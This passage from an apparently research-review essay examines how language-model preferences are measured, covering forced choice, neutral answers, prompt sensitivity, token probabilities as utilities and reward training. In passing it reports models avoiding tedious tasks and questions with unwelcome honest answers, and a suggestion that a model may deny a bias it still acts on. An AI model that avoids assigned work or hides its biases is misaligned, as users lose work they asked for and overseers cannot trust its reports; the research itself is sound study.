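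The logarithm makes these exchange rates sensitive to small errors. Suppose the curves for two countries both have a slope of 0.5 and are 1.15 points apart. The exchange rate is then e^(1.15/0.5), or about ten to one. If the true gap were half as large, the rate would be about three to one. If the format of the question had created the entire gap, the true rate would be one to one.

### What a tie means

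One objection to forced choice is that someone with no preference must still pick an option. A person who thinks both options are bad, or that the question makes no sense, will still write "A" or "B", and her answer might have little to do with what she would choose in real life.

Defenders reply that random utility models, the family that includes the Bradley-Terry and Thurstonian models, already represent indifference. If a model is indifferent between two options, its choices average out at 50% and the options receive the same score. Mazeika and colleagues also argue that position bias is a way of expressing indifference. GPT-4o picked "A" in both orders when offered $3,000 or a car. It took the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car when the sum was $1,000. Treating "always A" as a tie also made the fitted scores better at predicting new choices across many models.

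If the researcher averages both orders, the reply deals with the worry that arbitrary picks will look like preferences. But a 50% win rate may mean that the model is indifferent, unable to compare the options, or unwilling to answer, or that a strong position bias is hiding a mild preference. A model that favoured the first option unless the second was much better would give the same answers about the car.

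A researcher could tell some of these cases apart by making one option slightly better. If the model is indifferent between $3,000 and a car, it should take $3,010 over the car. If it can't compare the two, an extra $10 may not change its choice. GPT-4o's answers at $10,000 and $1,000 don't show which is true, because the changes were so large.

The reply also doesn't explain what happened when Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, let GPT-4o decline to choose. They asked it about every pair of the 11 countries from the exchange-rate experiment, in both directions and at the same temperature as the original study. One version used a four-point scale on which the model had to lean towards one country, and the other used a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle. GPT-4o favoured some countries over others on the four-point scale, but on the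 five-point scale it chose "No preference" in every comparison, so all 11 scored exactly 0.50.

If GPT-4o were indifferent in the way random utility models describe, its forced choices should also have averaged out to a tie. Khan and colleagues conclude that its answers are largely constructed in response to the question format. Mazeika and colleagues had anticipated part of this, writing that GPT-4o may deny favouring any country when asked outright and that the bias shows only in the pattern of its choices. On their view, post-training might have taught the model to say that all lives are equal without removing the underlying bias.

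Both readings are consistent with the results on the two scales, and more questions of the same kind are unlikely to decide between them. In the experiment, whatever pulled GPT-4o towards some countries was too weak to ever move it off the neutral answer. Khan and colleagues reproduced the finding that GPT-4o ranks countries when it must choose, but they did not test the ten-to-one figure, because they averaged ratings instead of fitting exchange rates.

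Khan and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite job applicants' cover letters in contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist, and asked five models to choose between the letters in 600 pairs. Asking for an explanation before the rating significantly changed the results on three of the six cultural dimensions. Forced-choice studies that accept only "A" or "B" don't allow such an explanation, so their rankings may not match what the same model would choose after writing out its reasons.

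### Adding "equal" and "it depends"

In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested how much the available answers matter across 24 models. They wanted to know whether the values a model endorses in general predict its choices in particular cases. They measured stated preferences by asking which of two values, such as privacy and creativity, should take priority, using a set of 16 values. They measured choices with 3,000 dilemmas, each with two possible actions. For instance, the model might be monitoring a clinical trial. Like Gu and colleagues, they call these hypothetical choices revealed preferences.

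Each action the model chose counted as a win for every value that supported it and a loss for every value on the other side. Mahajan and colleagues turned these results into Elo scores and compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The scoring is fairly crude, because creativity could gain points by often being on the same side as protection, even if it never affected a decision.

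Mahajan and colleagues began with forced choices in both the general questions and the dilemmas, and the correlations between the two varied widely across models. They then allowed "equal" and "it depends" as answers to the general questions. Depending on the model, between 48.2% and 100% of the answers were neutral. They dropped these and ranked the values by the remaining answers. For most models, the new ranking matched the forced choices in the dilemmas more closely, and for Llama 3.1 405B the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7.

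The improvement suggests that forced choice had mixed a few strong priorities with many arbitrary picks. But when Mahajan and colleagues allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas too, the correlation for many models dropped to around zero or below. Many models declined to choose in most dilemmas, leaving too few decisions to rank 16 values. The method needs decisive answers, which many models give only when forced to choose, so the low correlations don't show that these models act against their stated values.

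Whether more capable models matched their stated values better also depended on the answer format. Among the 16 models with a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, the correlation between capability and this match was 0.58 when only the general questions allowed neutral answers. With forced choices throughout, it was −0.2, which is too small to distinguish from zero in so few models. This complicates the claim by Mazeika and colleagues in *Utility Engineering* that coherence rises with capability, although they tested whether a model's choices between outcomes agree with each other, while Mahajan and colleagues tested whether a model's choices agree with its general principles.

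Mahajan and colleagues also tried to close the gap with a system prompt that gave each model its own stated ranking of the 16 values and told it to follow that order strictly in the dilemmas. A few small models improved modestly, but many got worse, including the Claude models, which did so consistently. If the ranking described what a model was trying to do, the reminder might have been expected to help, or at least do no harm.

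One possible explanation is that the stated ranking was never a good description of how these models choose. Another is that the instruction was hard to apply. It required the model to put its fifth value above its sixth every time, however little was at stake for the fifth, and few people who rank honesty above kindness would follow such a rule. The length of the list may matter too. Mahajan and colleagues point out that a similar prompt in *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities* improved alignment by about 23% with three values but only about 4% with six.

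### Blank lines and prices

A ranking should also stay the same when the prompt changes in ways that have nothing to do with the options. Mohammadi (2026), in *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, asked models to choose between a $200 flight that takes five hours and a $350 flight that takes two. Adding four invisible characters after the question raised the probability that Muse Glimmer would choose the cheaper flight from 0.438 to 0.531, making it the more likely choice. Adding five blank lines lowered the same probability for Gemma 4 12B from 0.915 to 0.593. On the Bradley-Terry scale, the blank lines narrowed the gap between the flights by 2.0 points, more than the 1.39-point gap that corresponds to an 80% win rate.

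Mohammadi chose these two cases to show what can happen, so they don't show how common such large shifts are. Mohammadi also ran a more systematic test of the word "only", which advertisers use to make a price seem small. Mohammadi wrote 1,024 versions of the flight question with minor differences in wording and format, and changed "costs $200" to "costs only $200" or its equivalent in each. The added word made Muse Glimmer more likely to choose the cheaper flight in 347 versions, less likely in 429 and no more or less likely in 248, so a researcher who tried just one version could have reported any of the three results.

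Researchers have to vary a prompt's wording to see how much the scores depend on it. Repeating one prompt a thousand times only gives a precise estimate of the model's answer to that exact prompt, including any effect of formatting such as blank lines.

Mohammadi also estimated how much of each answer depended on the flights themselves. The method adds the words of the prompt one at a time, in many different orders, and credits each word with the average change in the answer when it appears. For one flight question, the two prices and two travel times together received 11.2% of the credit. Over 16 versions of the question, the median share ranged from 8.6% for Muse Glimmer to 37.7% for Gemma 4 31B. These shares probably understate the role of the prices, because most of the prompts in the average are missing so many words that a price means little. Removing a price from the complete question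 changed the answer several times as much as its share suggests.

Mazeika and colleagues found much more stability. They translated their questions into six other languages, added typing errors, changed the labels from A and B to pairs such as Red and Blue, and placed the questions after long extracts of computer code. The scores from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini remained highly correlated throughout. Part of the difference may be that they measured correlation over hundreds of outcomes. Some comparisons, such as a kayak against an asteroid strike, should come out the same in any language, and these can keep the correlation high even if many closer comparisons change. They also kept the two-option format in all these checks, whereas the largest changes found by Khan and colleagues and Mahajan and colleagues came from adding a neutral answer.

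Distances between scores are probably less reliable than their order. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, a short description of a user's tastes and asked about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. They valued each item in two ways. Suppose a model estimates that the user would pay at most $400 for a flight priced at $300, and at most $500 for another priced at $350. The first is worth $100 more than its price and the second $150 more, so the second is the better offer by $50. Asked directly how much the second price could rise before the user had no preference between the flights, the model should also answer $50.

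Each model answered every question 15 times, and the two methods differed by more than chance could explain in 41.7% to 87.5% of the 48 comparisons, depending on the model. No model's answers all fitted a single set of values. With the best-fitting values, the typical error was 1.6% to 6.1% of the price for flights and apartments, but 18.9% to 44.9% for hotels. The two methods clearly favoured opposite offers in only one to six of the 48 comparisons, so the order was much more consistent than the amounts. This casts doubt on exchange rates like ten lives for one, which depend on the amounts.

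Ford and colleagues, like Mohammadi, studied models that were judging or imitating customers, so neither study tested what a model wants for itself. An inconsistent estimate of what a traveller would pay may only mean that the model predicts travellers badly. People's own estimates of what they would pay also change with the wording of the question. Because Ford and colleagues had no human participants, their audit can't show whether the models were less consistent than the travellers they described.

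## Token probabilities and preferences

The experiments described so far infer a ranking from a model's answers. With an open-weight model, whose internal settings anyone can download, a researcher can read the probabilities behind those answers directly. A single run gives the exact probability of every possible next token, so she doesn't need to ask the same question ten times and count the answers.

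Token probabilities also help researchers distinguish a model's preferences from the effects of sampling. Many chatbots use a setting called top-p, which discards the least likely tokens before sampling, so a count of replies includes the effect of that cut. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of how models pick a number from a range, measured the two separately. The models' picks were uneven, but a typical top-p cut added a median of only 0.035 to the unevenness, on a scale from 0 to 1, so the favourite numbers came from the models. Among the instruction-tuned models kept for the main test, the probability of giving any valid number ranged from 0.211 to almost 1. Counting only the valid answers would hide this variation.

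Some technical writers already describe these probabilities as preferences. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026), a paper on training methods, uses the term "preference strength" for the difference between the log probabilities a model assigns to two replies.

### Logits as utilities

The best argument for this usage is mathematical. The softmax function gives token i the probability

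e^(u_i / T) / (the sum of e^(u_j / T) over every token j),

where u_i is the token's logit and T is the temperature. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster prove that this rule is the same as a random utility model. Imagine that the software adds a random number to each logit and always takes the token with the highest total. If the random numbers are independent, come from a bell-like but lopsided curve called the Gumbel distribution, and are multiplied by T, each token wins with exactly its softmax probability.

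The proof fixes the random number that token i receives and works out the chance that every other token's total is lower. Because the random numbers are independent, this chance is a product of one term for each other token. Averaging it over the possible values of i's number gives 1 divided by the sum of e^((u_j − u_i) / T) over all tokens j, which is the softmax formula rearranged. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) notes that if the noise followed a bell curve instead, the result would be the Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted.

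If token probabilities are read as preferences, logits are utilities and temperature is the scale of the noise. Changing the temperature changes how often a model picks an option, but not its supposed preference. For example, suppose the logit for "A" is 1 higher than the logit for "B" and all other tokens have negligible probability. The model picks A 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% at temperature 0.5, and 62% at temperature 2.

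An economist studying shoppers has to infer their utilities from their purchases and guess how the noise is distributed. With a language model, the researcher can record the supposed utilities, the logits, directly, and she knows the noise distribution because the software adds the noise. The difference between two Gumbel draws is symmetric, so the noise favors neither token, and within a single prompt the token that is chosen more often always has the higher logit.

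But the proof doesn't show that a model has preferences. It applies to any program that ends in a softmax, including one that reads handwritten postcodes. For a smudged digit, such a program might give "7" a logit 1 point higher than "1". The same mathematics would assign "7" a higher utility, although the program has only estimated that the digit is more likely a 7 than a 1. Buchanan and Foster accept that the architecture doesn't guarantee stable preferences, which is why they tested for them.

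### Choosing between portfolios

They used seven open-weight models and five proprietary ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, and had each answer with a single letter. Every question offered two investment portfolios, each with an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures how widely the return might vary. Buchanan and Foster read the logits of the open-weight models and sampled repeated answers from the others. They assumed that a portfolio's value is

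m − c(s² + m²),

where m is the expected return, s is the standard deviation, both in per cent, and c measures aversion to risk. A model with c = 0 would care only about the expected return.

All 12 models had a positive c, from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B. A portfolio that returns 14% with a standard deviation of 40% is worth more than one that returns 10% with a standard deviation of 30% to any chooser whose c is below about 0.0050. At temperature 1, Qwen 3 14B, with a c of 0.0033, should choose the riskier portfolio about 70% of the time, and Ministral only about 38%. The fitted formula explained between 89% and 98% of the variation in the open-weight models' logit gaps, so their choices responded to risk and return in a fairly orderly way.

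For some models, the estimates changed substantially with the wording of the prompt. Buchanan and Foster repeated the test on the open-weight models with two other prompts, one that set out the figures as a compact list and one that replaced words such as "choose" with "select". Ministral's c fell from 0.0114 to about 0.0043 under both, which would make it slightly favour the riskier portfolio in the example. Llama 3.1 8B's c fell from 0.0091 to 0.0002 with the compact list, making it almost indifferent to risk. That drop is larger than the difference between the most and least risk-averse of the 12 models under the original prompt. Gemma 4 31B's c varied far less, staying between 0.0044 and 0.0050.

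Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others also changed the odds between the original two, though a sensible investor would ignore it. Under softmax, a third token cannot affect the ratio between the probabilities of two others within one prompt, but adding an option changes the prompt, so the model computes new logits. Buchanan and Foster scored each model from 0 to 1, with 1 meaning that the odds didn't change. Gemma 4 scored 0.122, which corresponds to a shift that would turn an even choice into a 94% to 6% split.

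Llama 3.1 8B had the best score on this test, 0.920, but that score overstates how well it did. Its logits responded almost 40 times less to a portfolio's value than Gemma 4's did, so its odds were all close to even and could shift only slightly. Relative to how strongly each model responds to value, Llama's shift may have been larger than Gemma's. The order of the options alone determined 14% of the open-weight models' choices between a safer portfolio and a more profitable one.

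Buchanan and Foster then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to have a risk attitude they chose, adjusting its weights until the logit gap between the two letters matched the gap that a chosen c would produce. Targets of 0.0001 and 0.0045 gave measured values of 0.000087 and 0.004560 on portfolios not seen in training. By their own standard errors, each target is more than three standard errors from the measured value, although they write that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals. The differences are still tiny in practice, and neither training run took more than two and a half hours.

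This training could be useful to a company that delegates investments to a model. The result is nearly circular as evidence that logits are utilities, because the training forced the logit gap to equal a utility difference and the test then measured the same gap. It does show that a risk attitude measured in a model may have been trained in by a developer in an afternoon. Buchanan and Foster did not test whether the retrained model was also more cautious in other areas, such as medical advice.

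### Expecting a murder and wanting one

A base model's probabilities estimate how likely a text is to continue in a certain way. Suppose a story reads "The prisoner begged for mercy. The warlord raised his sword and", and the model gives "struck" a probability of 0.8 and "hesitated" 0.1, most likely because warlords in stories usually strike. The logit gap is ln 8, or about 2.1, which on the utility reading is a strong preference for killing the prisoner. If the writer replaced the warlord with a kindly monk, the probabilities might reverse, but this would not be evidence that the model had become merciful.

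Researchers can't establish that a model prefers an outcome by measuring its token probabilities more accurately. The model may expect the outcome without favouring it, just as a weather forecaster can give rain a 90% chance without wanting rain.

Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that choosing by likelihood also produces a different pattern from choosing by value. In his example, a model chooses between two of three actions, A, B and C, at a time. It gives a 40% probability to the ranking A, B, C and 20% each to B, C, A, to C, A, B and to C, B, A. The rankings that put A above B total 60%, so the model gives A a 60% probability when choosing between the two. It likewise gives 60% to B over C and 60% to C over A. At temperature 0 it always picks the more probable option, so it chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, and a trader could charge it a small fee at every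 step around this circle.

An agent that was equally unsure about the rankings but chose by value would average each action's value over them. If first place is worth 2 points, second place 1 and last place 0, all three actions average 1 point, so the agent would be indifferent. More generally, averaging gives each action a single number, so the agent's preferences can't form a cycle.

Goldstein presents the result as a limit in principle, and it arises only when a model is quite uncertain. If one ranking had more than half the probability, the model would follow it in every pair and no cycle would appear. Cycles are rare in practice. Buchanan and Foster found none in four of their 12 models, although Claude 4.5 Haiku's choices agreed with a consistent order in only 86% of the cases that could test it. Goldstein also notes that his argument mainly concerns separate conversations, and that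 a model might stay consistent within a single conversation.

Post-training blurs the distinction between expecting and preferring. *Aren’t AIs just predicting the next token?*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of a dirty joke. ChatGPT may be able to predict that the joke ends in a swear word and still write a different punchline, because its training discouraged swearing. The companion calls this steering rather than prediction. The probability such a model assigns to a token is no longer just a forecast of what people would write.

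Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, studied models that stand in for survey respondents, with each call to the model meant to produce one person's answer. On more than half of the questions in an opinion survey, a tuned model playing the same person gave the same answer every time, even where it could describe how people's answers vary. Tuned models did worse than their base models in every model family the team could compare, and the gap grew with each stage of post-training.

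A 99% probability from a tuned model is therefore a poor estimate of how many people would give that answer, and it may be an equally poor measure of how much better the model considers that answer than the alternatives. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) tested this on school mathematics problems by forcing models to begin with less likely tokens and letting them finish. The base version of Gemma 4 31B got 70% of the problems right when it began with its most likely token and 55% when it began with its twentieth most likely. The tuned version put nearly all its probability on one opening token, yet it was about equally accurate with any of the 20. If the model valued correct answers, the large logit gaps between openings had almost nothing to do with value and may reflect only a habit of starting solutions in the same way.

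### One answer in many wordings

The frequency argument concerns response types, such as agreeing, but softmax assigns probabilities to tokens. A model can agree by writing "Yes", "Absolutely" or "That's right". Suppose three ways of saying yes have a probability of 20% each and the only way of saying no has 40%. The most likely string is then "no", even though the total probability of a yes answer is 60%.

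Temperature can therefore change which type of answer is more common, even though the logits stay the same. In the two-letter case, it changed how often A won but never put B ahead. If each of the four replies is a single token, "yes" answers make up 60% of the total at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, the software squares each probability, which gives 0.04 for each of the three ways of saying yes and 0.16 for "no". After rescaling, "yes" answers make up about 43%. At temperature 0, the model always says no.

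Each extra way of phrasing an answer can raise the total probability of that type of response without raising the utility of any single phrasing. Economists have a similar puzzle about buses. A commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus half the time, and then the bus company paints half its buses blue. If the blue bus counts as a new option with the same utility as the red one, the softmax rule predicts that she will drive only a third of the time, even though she doesn't care about the colour.

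*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes how different phrasings of the same answer compete for probability. "Computer" and "PC" split the probability of one answer, so a test that lists only "computer" will underrate it. The paper proposes comparing each option's probability after the question with its probability in that kind of task without the question. If an answer has a probability of 5% without the question and 10% with it, the question has doubled its probability. An answer that falls from 40% to 20% is still more probable than the first, but the question has halved its probability.

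*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a rule for when missing phrasings can't matter. If the total probability outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the top two, adding the missing phrasings to those options can't change which one ranks first. In the yes-or-no example, a researcher who listed only "Yes" and "No" would see 20% for "Yes" and 40% for "No", with the other 40% unlisted. That unlisted 40% exceeds the 20-point gap, so it is large enough to reverse her ranking, as it does in this example.

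Longer replies can be phrased in too many ways to list. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it falls as the reply gets longer. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a reply of 10 tokens has a probability of about 35% and one of 100 tokens has less than 0.003%. A short refusal can therefore be the most likely single string even if the model nearly always writes a helpful paragraph.

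A practical way to estimate how likely a model is to choose an action, whatever words it uses, is to sample many replies and sort them by meaning. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, did this with 22 models, using dilemmas such as whether to kill a gang leader to save hostages. They asked each question in three forms, with the two actions in both orders, and repeated each version ten times, which gave 60 answers. They sorted these by action using simple matching rules, and used another language model to classify the answers that the rules couldn't.

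The figure still applies to only one dilemma. When Sauter and Schirmer changed who was in danger, for example from strangers to "your family", or made the suffering more vivid, most models became more likely to break the moral rule, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points. Pooling the wordings rightly leaves these differences in place, because a family tie, unlike a change from "choose" to "select", may be a reason to act differently. But researchers have to decide which changes affect only the wording. They face the same kind of decision when sorting replies, since "Yes, but only in some cases" could count as agreement or as a separate type.

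### The first letter and the written answer

Multiple-choice questions seem to avoid the problem that the same answer can be worded in many ways, because each answer is a single letter. A researcher can then compare the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the first token, as *Social Priors* does. The method assumes that the model's full answer would match its first token.

In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) found that chatbots of the time often chose a different option in their written answer from the one whose letter had the highest first-token probability. They asked six models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families 414 questions from American opinion surveys, shuffling the options ten times. The written answer and the most probable letter disagreed 66% of the time for Llama 2 7B and 13% of the time for the larger Llama 2 70B.

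Many mismatches came from replies that didn't begin with a letter. A model might open with "Sure" or decline to give an opinion. Llama 2 7B declined in about half of its replies. In these cases the letters shared the little probability that remained, and the most probable letter predicted the model's answer poorly. Telling the models to start with a single letter reduced the mismatches for most models but did not eliminate them.

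An example in the prompt could also skew the first-token results. When the instructions included a sample ending in "Answer: C", the first-token method recorded Llama 2 70B as choosing C about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread much more evenly. For five of the six models, the written answers also changed less when the options were reordered. A researcher relying on the first token would have judged these models more biased and less consistent than they were in the written answers users see.

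Those models are old, and newer ones follow such instructions better. Buchanan and Foster also began their open-weight models' replies with "I choose Option", so that a letter was the natural next token. Most of the models then put more than 99% of the probability on the listed letters, but Llama 3.1 70B still put about a quarter of it on other tokens.

Asking for reasons first changed the results, as it did in Khan and colleagues' experiment with cover letters. When Buchanan and Foster let four models explain themselves before choosing a portfolio, Llama 3.1 8B's risk aversion fell by almost half, from 0.0091 to 0.0050, while Gemma 2 9B's rose from 0.0079 to 0.0097. They say that their method recovers the preference a model has before it reasons. For a chatbot that usually explains itself before recommending anything, the preference it has after reasoning is more relevant.

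### What reward training adds

Deployed chatbots are trained first to predict text and then with rewards, so their probabilities reflect both what was common in their training text and what raters favoured. In one standard form of reward training, a formula separates these two influences.

The training has two aims that pull against each other. It tries to raise the average reward of the model's replies, and it tries to keep the model close to a reference version of itself from before the training, so that it doesn't chase high scores by writing strange text. Write P0(y) for the probability of reply y in the reference model, P(y) for its probability in the new one and r(y) for its reward. For a given prompt, the training looks for the P that maximises

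the sum of P(y) × r(y), minus β × the sum of P(y) × ln(P(y) / P0(y)).

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two models are identical and grows as they become more different. β sets how heavily training penalises this difference.

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one reply to another can't improve the total. This means that r(y) − β ln(P(y) / P0(y)) must be the same for every reply, since otherwise the training could gain by shifting probability towards the replies where it was higher. Rearranging gives

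P(y) = P0(y) × e^(r(y) / β) / Z,

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The trained model thus takes each reply's old probability and multiplies it by a factor that depends on the reward. Writing this for two replies, A and B, and dividing one by the other removes Z:

r(A) − r(B) = β × [ln(P(A) / P(B)) − ln(P0(A) / P0(B))].

The gap in reward between replies A and B equals β times the change in the log-odds of A over B. Suppose the reference model gives A nine times as often as B, and the trained model gives it three times as often. The change is ln 3 − ln 9, or about −1.10, so B's reward was higher by 1.10β. If these are the only two replies, A has dropped from 90% to 75%. Someone who observed only the trained model would conclude that it prefers A, although B had the higher reward in training. B would have become the more frequent reply only if its reward had been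 higher by more than 2.20β.

Conversely, if raters had no preference between A and B, the odds would stay at nine to one, and the whole tendency would come from the reference model. Researchers who compare likelihoods to study sycophancy need the same baseline.

The formula applies to response types as well as single replies, but only if every wording of a type earns the same reward. In the earlier example, the model had three ways of saying yes, at 20% each, and one way of saying no, at 40%. If rewards multiply the probability of one cheerful "yes" by four and that of "no" by two, and leave the other two yeses unchanged, then before rescaling the yeses total 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.2 and "no" has 0.8. The odds are still three to two because the cheerful "yes" made up for the other two, which the raters liked less than "no". Yet the average reward was 0.46β for the three yeses and 0.69β for "no".

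The formula doesn't allow comparisons between prompts either. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) explains that Z differs from prompt to prompt, so the probabilities show differences in reward between replies to the same prompt but not the absolute reward of any reply. A researcher can't use them to show that training rewarded agreement about politics more than agreement about cooking.

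### Where training departs from the formula

The derivation assumes that training reaches the exact maximum, but real training stops after a limited number of steps, and the model learns only from the replies included in it. In common forms of reward training, the model writes sample replies and the trainer scores them. A reply with a probability of one in a million will almost never appear among a few hundred samples, so training can't reinforce it, however much raters would have liked it. Its absence from the finished model is therefore no evidence of a low reward. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) isolates the role of a reply's starting probability by first teaching copies of a model to produce a particular quotation 20% of the time and then rewarding that quotation.

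Training can also raise the probability of replies that nobody rated. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model directly on pairs of replies, without a separate scoring step, and widens the gap between the reply raters preferred and the one they didn't. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, show that this gap can widen while the probabilities of both replies fall. They trained small models on a single prompt that asked for agreement or disagreement with a statement. When they trained OLMo 1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most.

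The cause is how the model computes logits. It stores a list of numbers for each token, and words with similar meanings have similar lists. Training on "No" over "Never" pushes the model along the difference between the two lists. Roughly speaking, what the words share, including their negative meaning, cancels out, and the remainder may raise the logit of "Yes" more than that of "No". A researcher who applied the formula to "Yes" and "No" would conclude that the training had rewarded "Yes", even though the training never compared those two words.

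The same effect can appear on a larger scale. Razin and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on pairs of replies meant to make it refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a standard test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs whose two replies had the most similar internal representations prevented the drop. The increased compliance of the model trained on all the pairs was therefore misleading evidence of what its trainers wanted.

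The reward may carry over some of the reference model's tendencies. A reward model, the program that scores responses in place of human raters, is usually built from a language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Llama and on Gemma differed in how they scored words about agency, such as "achievement", and communion, such as "love", and that the underlying language models differed in the same way. A reward gap recovered from the formula could therefore partly reflect what was common in the text the language model was first trained on.

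That study also warns that changes in log-probability can exaggerate the importance of rare tokens. A token whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million gains 6.9 in log-probability, while one that rises from 10% to 90% gains only 2.2, although only the second change would be visible to users. The study therefore gives rare tokens less weight.

All of these comparisons require the probabilities from before the training, which users of commercial chatbots don't have. Suppose ChatGPT opens with "yes" ten times as often as with "no", as in the Post's count. The formula implies that training pushed against "yes" if the reference model's odds on the same prompts were twenty to one, and towards "yes" if they were two to one.

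## Whether measured preferences guide what a model does

If ChatGPT had a preference for agreeing, that preference should do more than make "yes" a likely first token. It might also affect which tasks the model picks, what it recommends and how hard it works. Several teams have tested whether preferences measured in one setting predict a model's behaviour in another, though their experiments involve chores, charities and good causes rather than agreement.

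### Picking a task and then doing it

In Wang and colleagues' chore experiment, 20 models each made 900 choices between a list of items and another list twice as long. Most pairs ranged from 5 items against 10 to 80 against 160. Three of the six chores were tedious: converting temperatures, sorting words alphabetically and writing Roman numerals. The other three were creative: writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms, such as "Never Actually Starts Anything" for NASA.

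Even at equal output lengths, models picked the shorter list more often when the work was tedious. This gap tended to be larger in models that scored higher on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several capability tests. The correlation was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering and 0.58 among the nine that never do, though 0.58 is too weak to distinguish from zero with so few models. The more capable reasoning models also tended to choose longer creative lists, so they weren't just saving tokens.

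But the tedious chores also differ from the creative ones in having right answers. A model that converts each temperature correctly 99% of the time has an 82% chance of getting 20 right and only a 67% chance of getting 40 right. It could therefore pick the shorter list to avoid mistakes, whereas a longer list of metaphors doesn't carry that risk. A boring chore without right answers, such as writing out 40 random six-digit numbers, would help separate the two explanations.

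Wang and colleagues also had the models choose which of two questions to answer. They took 180 questions from the website Quora, 20 for each of nine types, and added 20 "leisure" questions. To make these, they collected texts that models wrote when free to choose any topic, and had Llama 3.3 70B invent a casual question that might prompt each one, such as why scientists are only now discovering so much about fungi. Nearly every model chose the leisure questions most often, followed by requests to explain a concept or fix a problem. All 20 models avoided ethical judgments and product recommendations. The most and least preferred types were typically more than 600 Elo points apart. A gap of 600 points means a model would choose the preferred type about 97% of the time. The models' rankings were similar, with a median correlation of 0.79 between pairs of models.

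The leisure result gives the frequency argument some support, because it connects what models often write with what they choose. However, the language model Llama wrote all the leisure questions, and people wrote the rest. Llama was told to imitate messy human questions but may not have succeeded, and Wang and colleagues found separately that models favour well-written questions. The models could therefore have been choosing a style of question instead of a topic.

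In a larger set of 514 questions, Wang and colleagues estimated the effects of 15 features at once. Explicit obscenity lowered a question's score by 463 Elo points, and a high risk of harm lowered it by 120. Room for a very helpful answer raised it by 204. The models also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. Because the 20 models labelled the questions themselves and agreed only moderately on the labels, the direction of each effect is more reliable than its exact size.

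Anthropic has tested its own models in a similar way and published the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. For Claude Mythos Preview, it compared 3,600 synthetic tasks in pairs, according to *Task Preferences*, an online summary of the results. In every model tested, the strongest predictors of choice were how helpful, harmless and difficult a task was. Mythos Preview's choices had the highest correlation with difficulty. It was also the first model to show a statistically significant preference for agency, meaning complex tasks that let it explore on its own.

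A model that chose tasks mainly to avoid mistakes should not favour difficult ones, so these results are some evidence against that explanation of the chores. They also show that choices follow training, since developers train assistants to be helpful and harmless. Wang and colleagues note that Anthropic's cards cover only its own models and five features of a task, the fifth of which is urgency.

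Wang and colleagues' last experiment used 180 professional tasks from GDPval, a test published by OpenAI. Models tended to choose scientific and technical work over real estate, retail and finance. The models agreed with one another less than they had about questions, with a median correlation of 0.53. The software cut each reply off after 300 tokens to save money, but the models didn't know this when they chose.

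More capable models produced fewer cycles when choosing between questions, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the rate of cycles. Leaving out the six models with a strong position bias weakened this to −0.60. For the professional tasks, leaving out such models weakened the correlation to −0.25, which is indistinguishable from zero. Wang and colleagues prefer the figures for all 20 models because they consider a model incoherent if its choices form cycles, whatever the cause. That is reasonable for predicting what a model will choose, but a model can become more coherent just by no longer favouring the first option, without acquiring any new values.

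### What having to do the work adds

Wang and colleagues argue that their models had a reason to choose truthfully because the models had to do the tasks they picked. They also think it matters less whether a model suspects it is being tested, since its choice has real consequences and most choices have no obviously right answer.

Real consequences make people's choices more informative because experimenters already know that participants want money. With a model, the experiment is meant to test whether it minds doing 40 conversions, so experimenters can't assume that it does. Having to do the chosen task gives the model a reason to choose truthfully only if it already cares which task it gets.

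The model also names its choice on the first line, before doing any of the work. Unless it reasons first, it must give the letter without considering what each list would involve. It also has no memory of earlier trials, so it can't learn from a choice that turns out badly, as the shopper could after opening a bottle of tonic.

A simple control would offer the models the same pairs but tell them that no work would follow. If they chose the same way, the work would have made no difference, whereas if they stopped avoiding the longer tedious lists, that would suggest that the prospect of doing the work had affected their choices. All three of Wang and colleagues' experiments include the work, so they can't distinguish between these possibilities.

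The choices are still good evidence of a disposition, which is all that Wang and colleagues mean by a preference. A company that let an agent pick its own jobs from a queue might find that it leaves some until last. The origin of the disposition is less clear, because Wang and colleagues had no base models to compare. People often complain about sorting lists, so a model could have learned from their writing to avoid such work, before any post-training.

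### Rooms, letters and coins

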